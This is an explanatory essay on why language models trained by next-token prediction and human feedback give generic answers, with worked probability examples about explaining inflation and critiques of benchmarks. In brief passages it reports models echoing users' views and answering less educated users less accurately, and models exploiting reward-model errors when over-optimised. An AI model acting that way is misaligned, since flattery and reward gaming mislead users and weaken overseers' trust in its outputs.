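# Why language models answer as anyone might rather than as a given user wants, and why benchmark scores miss what users find useful

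## What does a language model do, and what does it mean to give a user what they want?

A language model is a computer program that reads a stretch of text and estimates how likely each possible next piece is. These pieces, called tokens, are whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around a language model. A user types a request, called a prompt, and the model adds one token at a time until the reply is complete. Companies train these models on vast amounts of existing writing, train them further to behave as assistants, and compare them by their scores on standard tests. Most of this training and testing happens before a given user asks a question. Users differ in why they ask and what they already know, so a reply that suits one can be useless to another.

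### How a model produces text

The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows how a model continues the words "So long and thanks for", using a vocabulary of only four tokens to keep the example readable. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, and the program then has to pick one. Sampling means picking at random according to these probabilities, so "all" comes up a little less than half the time and "that" about one time in twelve. The program adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the next token, and this repeats until the program picks a special token that marks the end.

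A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likely tokens. The model first computes a raw score $u_i$ for each token $i$, and the probability of that token at temperature $\tau$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}.$$

At $\tau = 1$ this gives the four probabilities above. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at $\tau = 0.5$ and to 0.95 at $\tau = 0.1$. At $\tau = 10$ the four tokens are nearly equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. Jurafsky and Martin note that always taking the most likely token produces generic and often repetitive text. If the probabilities are left unadjusted, each odd token is improbable, but there are so many of them that the model picks one fairly often, which makes the sentence strange. Temperature is a compromise between these two methods. It adds no information about the reader, and at any temperature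 the model still draws from the same ranking of likely next tokens.

A language model learns these probabilities through next-token prediction. Developers collect documents, mostly from the web, and at each position in a document the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, which is close to zero when that probability is near one and grows as the probability falls. Training makes small adjustments to the model's internal numbers to reduce the average penalty. Nobody has to label the documents, because the correct answer at each position is the next token in the text, so developers can train on enormous collections. Dolma, an open collection, holds three trillion tokens of web text, academic papers, code, books, encyclopedic material and social media posts, written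 by many people for many purposes.

### From base model to assistant

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token, and it can be hard to get it to answer a request directly. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) reprint an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models in *Post-training*, another chapter of the same textbook. The prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, in a few sentences. The model produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This doesn't answer the request, but it is a reasonable continuation of the text, because a line like the prompt could easily come from a list of similar requests.

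Larger base models do the same. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output began with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from that base model, answered the same prompt in two sentences, with Bush's name and his dates in office.

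Developers turn a base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which developers continue next-token training on requests paired with good responses. Much of the rest depends on people's judgements. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and a separate model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give any answer a single score for quality. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result, they also train directly on whether the answer is right.

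Developers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. MMLU, a well-known example, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas from medicine to law. One of its microeconomics questions asks why the government discourages monopolies and offers four reasons. The answer marked correct is D, that monopolies bring higher prices, lower output and a loss to consumers. A model's score is the share of questions on which it picks the marked answer, so it doesn't measure whether the model could explain monopolies to anybody.

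### The prompt, the want and the interest

When someone types "Explain inflation", "what they asked for" could mean at least three different things: what the prompt says, what the person wants from the answer, or what would be good for them.

The prompt leaves out who is asking, what they already know, how long they are prepared to read and what they mean to do with the explanation. Even the subject is ambiguous, since cosmologists use "inflation" for a rapid expansion of the early universe. Prompts like this are common. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort 3,580 queries by type, drawing them from five datasets that researchers use to test models. About 76% were open-ended, meaning that many different detailed responses would be valid. About 19% depended on opinion or personal values, and 18% lacked information that any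 answer would need (a query could fall under more than one type). An open-ended query does not necessarily depend on the asker's circumstances, so three language models also separately judged whether each query needed more context. All three agreed that 1,881 did, a little over half. Most of the sample came from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, so the figures describe free-form questions and would look very different for a multiple-choice exam. One of the paper's examples, "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?", is similar to the inflation prompt, because a good answer depends on how much biology the user knows.

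Developers usually put a system prompt, a standing text that sets the assistant's role and tone, before the user's words in the model's input. Jurafsky and Martin report that the system prompt for Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, is 1,700 words long and includes an instruction to answer very simple questions concisely and complex, open-ended ones thoroughly. But "Explain inflation" could be either kind of question, depending on who typed it, and general instructions like this don't help the model tell which.

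What a user wants can differ from what they ask for. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six possible aims for an AI system, the simplest of which is to follow instructions literally. The standard warning is King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. Gabriel therefore separates instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences a person's behaviour reveals, and the preferences the person would have if rational and well informed. The last three are all accounts of what a person wants, but they can disagree, and some are easier to observe than others. A system can record behaviour, but Gabriel points out that many different goals fit the same behaviour. A user who spends ten minutes on a technical answer about inflation may be an economist enjoying the detail or a beginner stuck on the second paragraph.

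A person's interest is what would be good for them, whether or not they want it. A student with an essay due tomorrow may want three paragraphs to hand in, but might be better off with an explanation they could put into their own words. Technology companies collect clicks as signals, but *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that a person can click on a link without benefiting from it and without the click reflecting their values. Gabriel lists reasons why people may choose things that don't benefit them. They may not know that a choice will harm them, they may be addicted, or they may heavily discount the future. They may also have lowered their hopes to fit poor circumstances, so that they ask for less than they would otherwise want.

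This does not license an assistant to override its users for their own good. Gabriel thinks that people broadly agree on the core elements of well-being, and autonomy is on the list along with health, security and education. An assistant that gave the student a lesson and refused the three paragraphs would serve one of those goods at some cost to another. In the case of inflation the stakes are low and the simplest policy is probably to give people the explanation they are after. Elsewhere, with medical or financial questions for instance, want and interest can diverge enough to matter a good deal. (Gabriel's sixth aim, moral values, deals mainly with what is owed to everyone else. Stealing might be in my interest, and I would still have no right to help with it.)

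### An example with numbers

Utility is a number for how good an answer is for a particular user, which lets us say how far the answer falls short for them. Here it runs from 0, for a useless answer, to 1, for the best possible answer.

Suppose 60% of the people who send "Explain inflation" are novices and 40% are experts, and a model might give any of three answers. The plain answer says that prices in general are rising, so the same money buys less, and uses a basket of groceries as an example. The technical answer discusses price indices, expectations and monetary policy without defining any terms. The mixed answer starts with the groceries and works up to the economics, explaining terms along the way. The utilities in the table are invented.

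| Answer | Utility for a novice (60% of users) | Utility for an expert (40% of users) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Mixed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Technical | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

The average weights each group by its share of users. For the plain answer it is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$.

The mixed answer is much better on average, but novices do slightly better with the plain answer and experts do better with the technical one. If a model has only the two words of the prompt and must give everyone the same answer, the mixed answer is the sensible choice. A model that can find out who is asking can do better for both groups.

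The table relies on two assumptions. The first is that a novice's 0.8 and an expert's 0.8 are the same amount of good, since otherwise the averages would mean nothing. This is a strong assumption, because a utility function, as Gabriel describes it, only ranks alternatives by preference, and a ranking does not show how much one person's gain is worth compared with another's loss. The second is that what each person wants from the explanation is also what would be good for them, so that a single number can stand for both. That is plausible for a question about inflation but less so for the student's essay.

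*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a more general objection to treating such numbers as central. It argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons. A preference is therefore good evidence of what someone values, it argues, but an AI system should not treat satisfying it as the goal in itself. This is a strong objection to any claim that utilities like these capture everything that matters about an answer. It is a weaker objection to their use here, which is only to show that one answer can be good for one reader and bad for another, and that an average can hide this.

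### Two gaps

One gap is between what a model is trained to do and what the user needs. The next-token penalty does not measure how useful an answer is to anyone. How often a base model gives a technical account of inflation depends on its training documents and the wording of the prompt. The 60:40 split between novices and experts affects this only to the extent that the documents or wording happen to reflect it. OpenAI acknowledged the general problem in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. OpenAI explained that it had trained the earlier GPT-3 to predict the next word of internet text, which differs from safely performing the task a user wants.

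Predicting text would differ from giving the best response even if the prediction were perfect. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, illustrate this with a coin that lands heads more often than tails. A model that matches the record of tosses must sometimes produce "tails", but the best guess about the next toss is always "heads". Post-training moves a model towards responding well, but it relies on raters' judgements, and a rater may prefer a plain answer when the user needed a technical one.

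The other gap lies between benchmark scores and usefulness. The person asking cares about user-defined usefulness, meaning how far the model helps them reach their own goal by their own standard. A benchmark's designers choose the tasks and the scoring rule in advance, and a model that could explain inflation only to economists would still get full marks on a multiple-choice question about it. Tests that ask people to judge whole answers are closer to real use, but the judges often have to guess who the answer is for. When Malaviya and colleagues gave judges invented details about the asker, such as their expertise or the purpose of the question, this sometimes reversed which of two models came out ahead.

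## Why does next-token training produce answers that anyone might have written?

A language model that predicted its training documents perfectly would still explain inflation badly to many users. It would explain it in the ways the writers of those documents had, using each way as often as they did. The user would affect the answer only through the words they typed. This follows from the next-token penalty in a few lines of algebra.

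### The best possible predictor

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a complete answer. In the body of writing that the training documents come from, $y$ follows $x$ some share of the time, $p(y\mid x)$. The model gives the same answer a probability $q(y\mid x)$, which it builds up by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens one after another. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the next-token penalties along an answer add up to $-\log q(y\mid x)$. The average penalty over everything that follows $x$ is

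$$L(q) = -\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log q(y\mid x),$$

which statisticians call the cross-entropy. It splits into two parts:

$$L(q) = -\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x) \;+\; \sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}.$$

The first part, the entropy of the data, doesn't contain $q$, so training can't change it. The second part, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is never negative and reaches zero only when $q$ equals $p$ for every answer. This follows because $\log t \le t-1$ for any positive $t$, with equality only at $t=1$. Setting $t=q/p$ shows that the second part is at least $\sum_y (p-q)$, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The best possible next-token predictor therefore reproduces the frequencies of its source, and any departure from them raises the penalty, even one that users would welcome.

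Suppose that 50% of the training texts that answer "Explain inflation" are technical, 20% are mixed and 30% are plain. (These shares are invented, like the utilities in the earlier table, and each kind of answer counts as a single string.) A model that matches these shares has an average penalty of 1.03, using natural logarithms. A second model, which gives the mixed answer 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, has a penalty of 2.42, but its answers would be worth 0.77 on average to the users in the example, compared with 0.53 for the first model. Further next-token training on the same documents would push the second model back towards the first, making its answers less useful to those users.

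Trained models only approximate the optimum that the algebra describes. Holtzman (2023), in *Interpretation Errors*, gives two reasons. Language is so complex that there is never enough data to determine the distribution fully, and each model design learns some patterns more easily than others, which distorts the result systematically. Some models, for instance, get stuck repeating the same phrase. Still, there is no reason to expect these errors to bring answers closer to what the person asking needs.

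### A mixture of writers

Many people wrote the training data, for many reasons. Sort them into kinds, $a$, according to who they are, what they are trying to do and whom they are writing for. The ordinary rules of probability then give

$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_a p(a\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,a).$$

Here $p(a\mid x)$ is the share of continuations of $x$ that come from writers of kind $a$, and $p(y\mid x,a)$ is how often such a writer produces $y$. Sampling from an ideal base model gives the same results as picking a kind of writer with probability $p(a\mid x)$ and letting a writer of that kind continue $x$. The model need not work this way internally, since the equation holds for any distribution and any way of sorting the writers into kinds.

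The text after "Explain inflation" might come from a lecturer or a journalist, but it might also come from someone writing an exam, who would add another question. *Aligning Massive Models* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives an example in which the base version of GPT-3 was asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model continued with questions about how to make a bomb and how to get away with manslaughter, then commented on the sort of people who ask such things. It neither gave instructions nor refused. Apparently, it treated the question as most likely to be part of a list in someone's rant.

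*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, looks at the same base model, which OpenAI called davinci. A prompt leaves many details open, and each sample fills them in differently. According to the post, these include details of the past and present as well as what happens next, so two samples from one prompt can be inconsistent about the situation in which the prompt was written.

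The equation doesn't represent the person reading the answer or how much it helps them. Writers think about their readers, so an intended audience enters through $a$, but it is the audience of the original document. For example, a lecturer's notes on inflation suit that lecturer's students, even when someone else reads them.

With the invented shares, sampling gives an average utility of

$$0.3\times0.58 + 0.2\times0.80 + 0.5\times0.40 = 0.534.$$

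Novices do worst. Half the time they get the technical answer, which is worth nothing to them, so they average 0.43, compared with 0.69 for experts.

Collecting a more representative set of documents doesn't solve this problem. Half the writers are technical and only 40% of the users are experts, but suppose the writers matched the users exactly, with 60% giving the plain answer and 40% the technical one. The average would then be $0.6\times0.58+0.4\times0.40=0.508$, which is slightly lower than before. Answers would still go to users at random, so a novice would get the technical answer 40% of the time and an expert would get the plain one 60% of the time. The mixed answer, which suits both groups, would also disappear.

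A random draw has some merit because it reflects the variety of purposes people have when they write. But someone with a question would presumably prefer to choose the answer's purpose, or to get an answer that serves several purposes tolerably well.

### Why a lower temperature doesn't fix it

Always choosing the most likely answer instead of sampling makes the result worse in the example. The most likely answer is the technical one, which has an average utility of 0.40.

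Intermediate settings give intermediate results. Applying the temperature formula to the three whole answers at $\tau=0.5$ raises the technical answer's share from 50% to 66%, and the average utility falls to 0.485. Raising the temperature helps a little, but even when all three answers are equally likely the average is only 0.593. In a real model a very high temperature would also make nonsense likely. (Real systems apply temperature to each token and not to whole answers, so the exact figures would differ.)

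Changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking of the answers, and here the most useful one, the mixed answer, ranks last. If half the writers had given it, a low temperature would have worked well. Low temperatures often do work for factual questions, probably because the most common answer among people who write about a subject is usually right.

### Three targets for one set of probabilities

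A set of probabilities over answers can be aiming at different things. Wagner and Abend, whose biased coin illustrated the gap between matching a record and making a good guess, distinguish three targets. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but people writing about coin tosses report heads 70% of the time, perhaps because heads is the customary example. (The percentages are illustrative.)

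| Target | What it describes | How often the output should be "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Source distribution | What people write | 70% |
| Event distribution | What happens in the world | 60% |
| Best response | The guess most likely to be right | 100% |

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, but guessing heads at random 60% of the time is right only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of the time.

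Next-token training aims to match the source distribution, which is how often things appear in the training documents. This matches the event distribution, which is how often things happen in the world, only if the documents report events faithfully and as often as they happen. They rarely do. Wagner and Abend mention a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom say that a banana is yellow.

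Sometimes it isn't clear which events the text should match. When a prompt asked davinci for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model spread its probabilities fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The preference was absent when the prompt said the number came from a die. As *Mysteries of mode collapse* points out, people are probably bad at producing random numbers, so an uneven distribution could be the correct prediction of what a person would say.

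The gap between the event distribution and the best response matters more for an assistant. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and the evidence available to the model makes it 80% likely. A model that sampled its answer according to this probability would say "Yes" in 80% of conversations and "No" in the other 20%. One user in five would be told that something probably true is false, and no user would learn that the answer was uncertain. It would be much better to answer "Probably" every time, because that conveys the uncertainty to every user.

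This takes some skill, and a weaker model trained to give its single best answer might say "Yes" every time. Variation is also useful when a user wants to choose the best of several drafts, or when a program runs a model many times and takes a majority vote.

Wagner and Abend give a similar example in which someone asks whether the Earth is flat or round. Using a survey of American adults, they imagine a model that answers "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "I'm not sure" the rest. This model would represent public opinion fairly, but in about one conversation in ten it would argue that the Earth is flat, possibly with complete confidence. Wagner and Abend prefer a model that always says that most people believe the Earth is round, that the scientific evidence supports them, and that a minority disagree.

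They direct this argument at proposals for models whose answers mirror the spread of opinion in a population. The argument is convincing for factual questions. It is less clearly convincing for questions of value, where no answer is simply wrong. Even then, a user who gets one randomly chosen opinion, stated as if settled, doesn't learn that there are others.

Some tasks don't have this problem. Wagner and Abend think sampling from the source distribution is appropriate for continuing a story in an original way. When nearly everyone who answers a question gives the same correct answer, as with the capital of France, all three targets lead to almost the same output. The targets differ most on questions with many reasonable answers, and about three quarters of the queries in Malaviya and colleagues' sample were open-ended.

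Wagner and Abend's account also leaves out the individual reader. They say that an assistant should choose the response that scores highest for quality, meaning such things as truthfulness and avoiding harm, so each response gets a single score. In the inflation example, all three answers could be perfectly truthful and harmless, and the choice between them would still depend on who was asking.

### Likely text and good text

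*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 OpenAI paper by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, gives several causes of the mismatch between likelihood and quality. One is that the training penalty doesn't distinguish important errors from trivial ones. If a document says "Thursday" and the model gave most of its probability to "Tuesday", the penalty depends only on how little probability it gave to "Thursday". The penalty can be the same when the model favors "large" and the document says "big", although the first mistake could make someone miss an appointment and the second would hardly matter.

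Another cause is that the model must give some probability to every human example, including the bad ones. Stiennon and colleagues worked with Reddit posts and the short summaries their writers had added. In one post, a young man asks for advice before his first ever date. His summary calls it a first date after three years in a relationship, which would give most readers a different idea of his situation. Next-token training treats that summary as a correct answer.

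The last cause they give arises when the model is in use. During training it always continues text that a person wrote, but when it generates an answer it continues its own text. An early mistake can therefore leave it continuing a kind of text that was rare in the training documents.

Stiennon and colleagues then tested models trained only to predict the authors' summaries against models trained further on people's comparisons of summaries. Hired judges preferred a comparison-trained model's summaries to the authors' own 61% of the time, but preferred those of a purely predictive model ten times its size only 43% of the time. The comparison-trained models wrote longer summaries, which explains part of their advantage. Controlling for length lowered their preference rate by about 5%.

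The researchers generated all of these summaries at temperature zero because it worked better than higher settings. So choosing the most likely tokens helped here, unlike in the inflation example. But the large predictive model's summaries still lost more comparisons than they won against the summaries it was trained to imitate.

The judges had a fairly definite reader in mind, because they were told to consider how faithfully a summary would convey the post to someone who could read only the summary. Likely text and good text can therefore differ even when everyone agrees on who the reader is. When different readers need different things, that adds another source of error.

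Holtzman also points out that a model assigns probabilities to strings of words, and several strings can express the same idea, such as "computer" and "PC". Suppose a model gives the right idea a total probability of 55%, divided among three wordings with 25%, 20% and 10%, and gives a wrong idea 30% in a single wording. The right idea is more probable, but the most probable string is wrong.

Holtzman argues that a language model's probabilities track how often people would give an answer more closely than whether the answer is correct. To correct for this, Holtzman adjusted the score of each option in a multiple-choice question for how likely its wording was in that kind of task, whatever the question. This improved results without retraining, so at least some of the apparent errors came from treating probability as a measure of correctness.

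### Writing a prompt that people would answer well

If a base model continues a prompt as people would, users can try to write an opening that people would continue in a useful way. Early users of GPT-3 found that it could add two-digit numbers, but did so more reliably when the prompt began with a few worked sums, such as 48 + 76 = 124. These examples made it more likely that the text was a list of sums with correct answers, and probably taught the model little about addition.

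Wagner and Abend express this with Bayes' rule. Let $f$ be a rule for turning questions into answers, such as "give the correct sum". The probability that a text with prompt $x$ follows this rule is

$$p(f\mid x) \propto p(f)\,p(x\mid f).$$

Worked examples raise the second factor for the rules that fit them. The alternative is to change the model itself. On this account, instruction tuning trains $p(f\mid x)$ for prompts that look like instructions, and RLHF trains the first factor, $p(f)$.

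Designing a prompt can be seen as a small alignment problem, meaning a problem of getting a system to do what someone wants. This is separate from making the model more capable. A more capable base model is better at predicting what people would write after a given prompt, but whether that text is what the user wants still depends on the prompt.

An extreme case is a prompt that asks for a workable design for a cheap fusion generator. Documents that claim to contain one are mostly the work of cranks, so a better predictor would produce more convincing crank writing. A more ingenious prompt might have sections on the electric motor, the radio antenna and the water pump, each with an accurate description of how the device works, followed by an empty section headed "Fusion generator". This could work, or it could produce science-fiction jargon, depending on which is likelier in a document laid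 out like that. Even if the model had somehow learned all the physics it needed, pure imitation would give it no reason to use that knowledge where a human author couldn't have. (Training on whether results are correct is different, because in subjects where a program can check the result it rewards a right answer that no person has ever written.)

One could find all this unremarkable. Training a system on inputs paired with the outputs you want is ordinary supervised learning, which has worked for decades, and researchers have long combined it with a first stage of training on unlabelled data. On this view, text completion was just the way people happened to give GPT-3 instructions, and a developer who collected enough requests and good answers could solve the problem with some months of engineering.

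Whether that is right depends on how well examples can specify what a person wants. A few sums are enough to specify addition. "Explain this well" is much harder to specify, and a system trained to predict what some group of people would say about it has learned a proxy for the real aim. Similarly, a customer who hands over a written specification and waits for the finished program is often disappointed, because the specification left out things the customer cared about. The sceptic can reply that this happens because programmers are slow and expensive, and that when a new version costs nothing, the customer can change the specification and try again.

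Instruction tuning is more or less the solution the sceptic proposed, and it is a large part of why assistants now answer a request instead of adding more requests to it. But it applies the same cross-entropy penalty to new documents, so the same derivation holds, with the people who wrote the example answers replacing those who wrote the web. As Wagner and Abend note, developers choose these examples to be helpful, which removes the ranters and the exam setters. If half of the remaining writers would explain inflation technically, an ideal model would still do so half the time. Easy revision also helps only users who can see what is wrong with an answer. A beginner who gets a confident but mistaken explanation may not know that it needs revising.

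### What the context can supply

A good next-token predictor uses every clue in the text, including clues about the person asking, which is a serious objection to the claim that next-token prediction ignores the reader. The weights $p(a\mid x)$ depend on the prompt, so wording that would draw replies from only some kinds of writer shifts the mixture towards those writers.

Describing the reader in the prompt can make the answer much more useful. Suppose a novice types "Explain inflation to someone who has never studied economics", and 90% of the texts that follow such a request are plain, 9% are mixed and 1% are technical. The novice's average utility then rises from 0.43 to 0.88, close to the maximum of 0.9. Better predictors can also use fainter clues, such as vocabulary, spelling or an earlier question in the same conversation.

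The improvement comes entirely from information in the text. When a novice and an expert type the same two words, the model receives the same input and must produce the same distribution of answers, however well it predicts. With only those two words, no method of choosing answers can beat the mixed answer's average of 0.80. A model that knew who was asking could reach $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times1.0=0.94$.

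Faint clues about the user don't close much of this gap. With these utilities, the mixed answer remains the best choice unless the chance that the user is an expert rises above 80% or falls below 12.5%. Slightly formal phrasing would hardly justify a switch. The model would need clearer evidence, such as the user's own description or reply to a question.

A base model can also make poor use of clues about the user. It learns what people tend to write to or around a certain kind of person, which may not be what would help that person. Steinhardt reports that models became more likely to express a user's views when they could guess those views from the earlier dialogue. This appeared only in models with more than about 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which were also better at inferring things about the user.

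Steinhardt also reports that models answered factual questions less accurately when the context showed that the user was less educated. These findings date from 2023 or earlier, and they don't establish how often current assistants do the same. But the mixture would lead us to expect them, because if people who ask basic questions online tend to get careless replies, an accurate predictor will answer such questions carelessly too.

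A user can counter this by describing the writer as well as the reader, for example by asking for the explanation a careful economist would give a beginner. But a beginner may not know to ask for that. Developers can partly remove the need by training the model to answer every prompt as one helpful character, the Assistant, though this usually makes its answers somewhat less varied. The Assistant still has to infer from the conversation whether the user is a beginner.

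## What changes when models are trained on human feedback?

Training on human feedback makes a model favour answers that a group of raters approved of over answers that people most often write. This makes the model far more useful, but also makes its answers more alike. Because the raters don't know who is asking, they can steer the model away from what some users need. OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, is long obsolete but still a good example because its developers described each step in detail.

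### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI changed GPT-3, a base model, in three steps.

First, contractors demonstrated good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict those answers. The contractors also wrote most of the prompts, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3.

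Next came comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst, and each ranking supplied a set of pairs. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

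The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores to calculate the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. Equal scores give each answer an even chance, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The last step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 more customer prompts. The reward model scored the answers, so no person had to read them. OpenAI also subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the model moved away from the version trained on demonstrations, because a model optimized too heavily for a reward model's score starts to exploit the reward model's errors. All of this took less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3's original training.

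Raters then compared the models on prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is the same size, 85 ± 3% of the time, and 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt, which puts worked examples before the request. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour searching for the best such prompt. Raters also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3, and InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 tuned on public academic datasets. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3, 21% of the time against 41%.

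Some of the improvement came from answering the request. GPT-3 sometimes continued a prompt as the writer of an exam or a list might, and InstructGPT mostly did not. When a prompt asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When a prompt asked what a list in some computer code was for, GPT-3 offered four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct.

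### Whose approval the model learned

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It chose people who did well on a screening test of how well they spotted sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, about three quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a degree. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American, at 17%.

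Ouyang and colleagues say they fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" in general. The researchers wrote the rating instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had mostly joined through a waiting list that began with the company's own employees. The contractors disagreed with one another on about a quarter of comparisons.

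The most important fact for usefulness is that the raters had not written the prompts, so they had to guess from the text alone what each user wanted. They skipped a prompt if the task was very unclear. In the final evaluations, raters were told to settle borderline cases by picking the output they would rather get from a customer assistant helping them with the task. A rater who had never studied economics could conscientiously follow that instruction and always choose the plain explanation of inflation.

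OpenAI also asked a separate group of raters, who had produced no training data and who preferred InstructGPT about as often, so the result was not limited to the original 40. But the new raters came from the same two companies and knew no more about the users, so their agreement doesn't show that the users would have agreed.

The raters' instructions could also affect the answers in ways no user had asked for. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict this and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

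### What the reward does to the probabilities

A short formula describes the result of ideal training of this kind. Let $p_0(y)$ be the old model's probability of answer $y$ and $p(y)$ the new model's. Training looks for the probabilities that maximise

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \lambda \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again, which here measures how far the new model has moved from the old one, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving. The best choice is

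$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for $r(y)$ and put the result into the quantity above. It becomes

$$\lambda\log Z \;-\; \lambda\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}.$$

Training can't change $Z$, and the remaining sum is another divergence, so the best it can do is make $p$ equal to $p^*$.

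Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that training with a KL penalty, which keeps the new model close to the old one, has the form of Bayes' rule. The old model supplies the prior probabilities and the reward acts as evidence. On this reading, human feedback reweights the answers the model could already give. It can make a rare answer common, but it can't produce an answer to which the old model gave zero probability.

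Suppose all the raters are novices and the reward model has learned their utilities exactly, which are 0.9 for the plain explanation of inflation, 0.8 for the mixed one and 0 for the technical one. The old shares are 30%, 20% and 50%, as in the earlier example. With $\lambda = 0.2$, training multiplies the plain answer's share by $e^{4.5}\approx 90$, the mixed answer's by $e^{4}\approx 55$ and the technical answer's by 1. The products are 27.0, 10.9 and 0.5, and dividing each by their total gives new shares of about 70%, 28% and 1%.

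| $\lambda$ | Plain | Mixed | Technical | Average utility, novices | Average utility, experts | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 44% | 26% | 30% | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 28% | 1% | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 92% | 8% | 0% | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.60 |

At $\lambda=0.2$, novices do twice as well as they did before, and experts do less than half as well. An expert who kept asking for a new answer would now need about 77 attempts, on average, to get the technical one, up from two. Training harder on the same approval eventually makes users as a whole worse off, because as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero the model always gives the plain answer, which is worth only 0.58 on average. Korbak and colleagues stress that a model trained without any penalty would settle on the highest-scoring answer even if the reward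 captured people's preferences perfectly.

The example overstates the harm in one respect, because the formula applies to each prompt separately. "Explain inflation to an economist" is a different prompt, and a novice rater can infer from it that a technical answer would suit the user. The raters judged that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints in a request more often than GPT-3 did. So human feedback probably makes it more useful for users to describe themselves, while making the default answer worse for experts who don't.

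### Answers that a program can check

When a program checks the answers, the simplest reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\lambda=0.2$, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^5\approx148$, so a model that was right half the time would be right more than 99% of the time. This kind of training is especially valuable in mathematics and programming because no rater has to be able to solve the problem.

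Training a model on rewards from a program that checks its answers does nothing to fit those answers to the reader. All three explanations of inflation could be correct, in which case they would earn the same reward and keep their shares of 30%, 20% and 50%. A program can check some requests that a user states, such as a word limit or a format, but it can't check whether an explanation was at the right level for a user who never mentioned theirs.

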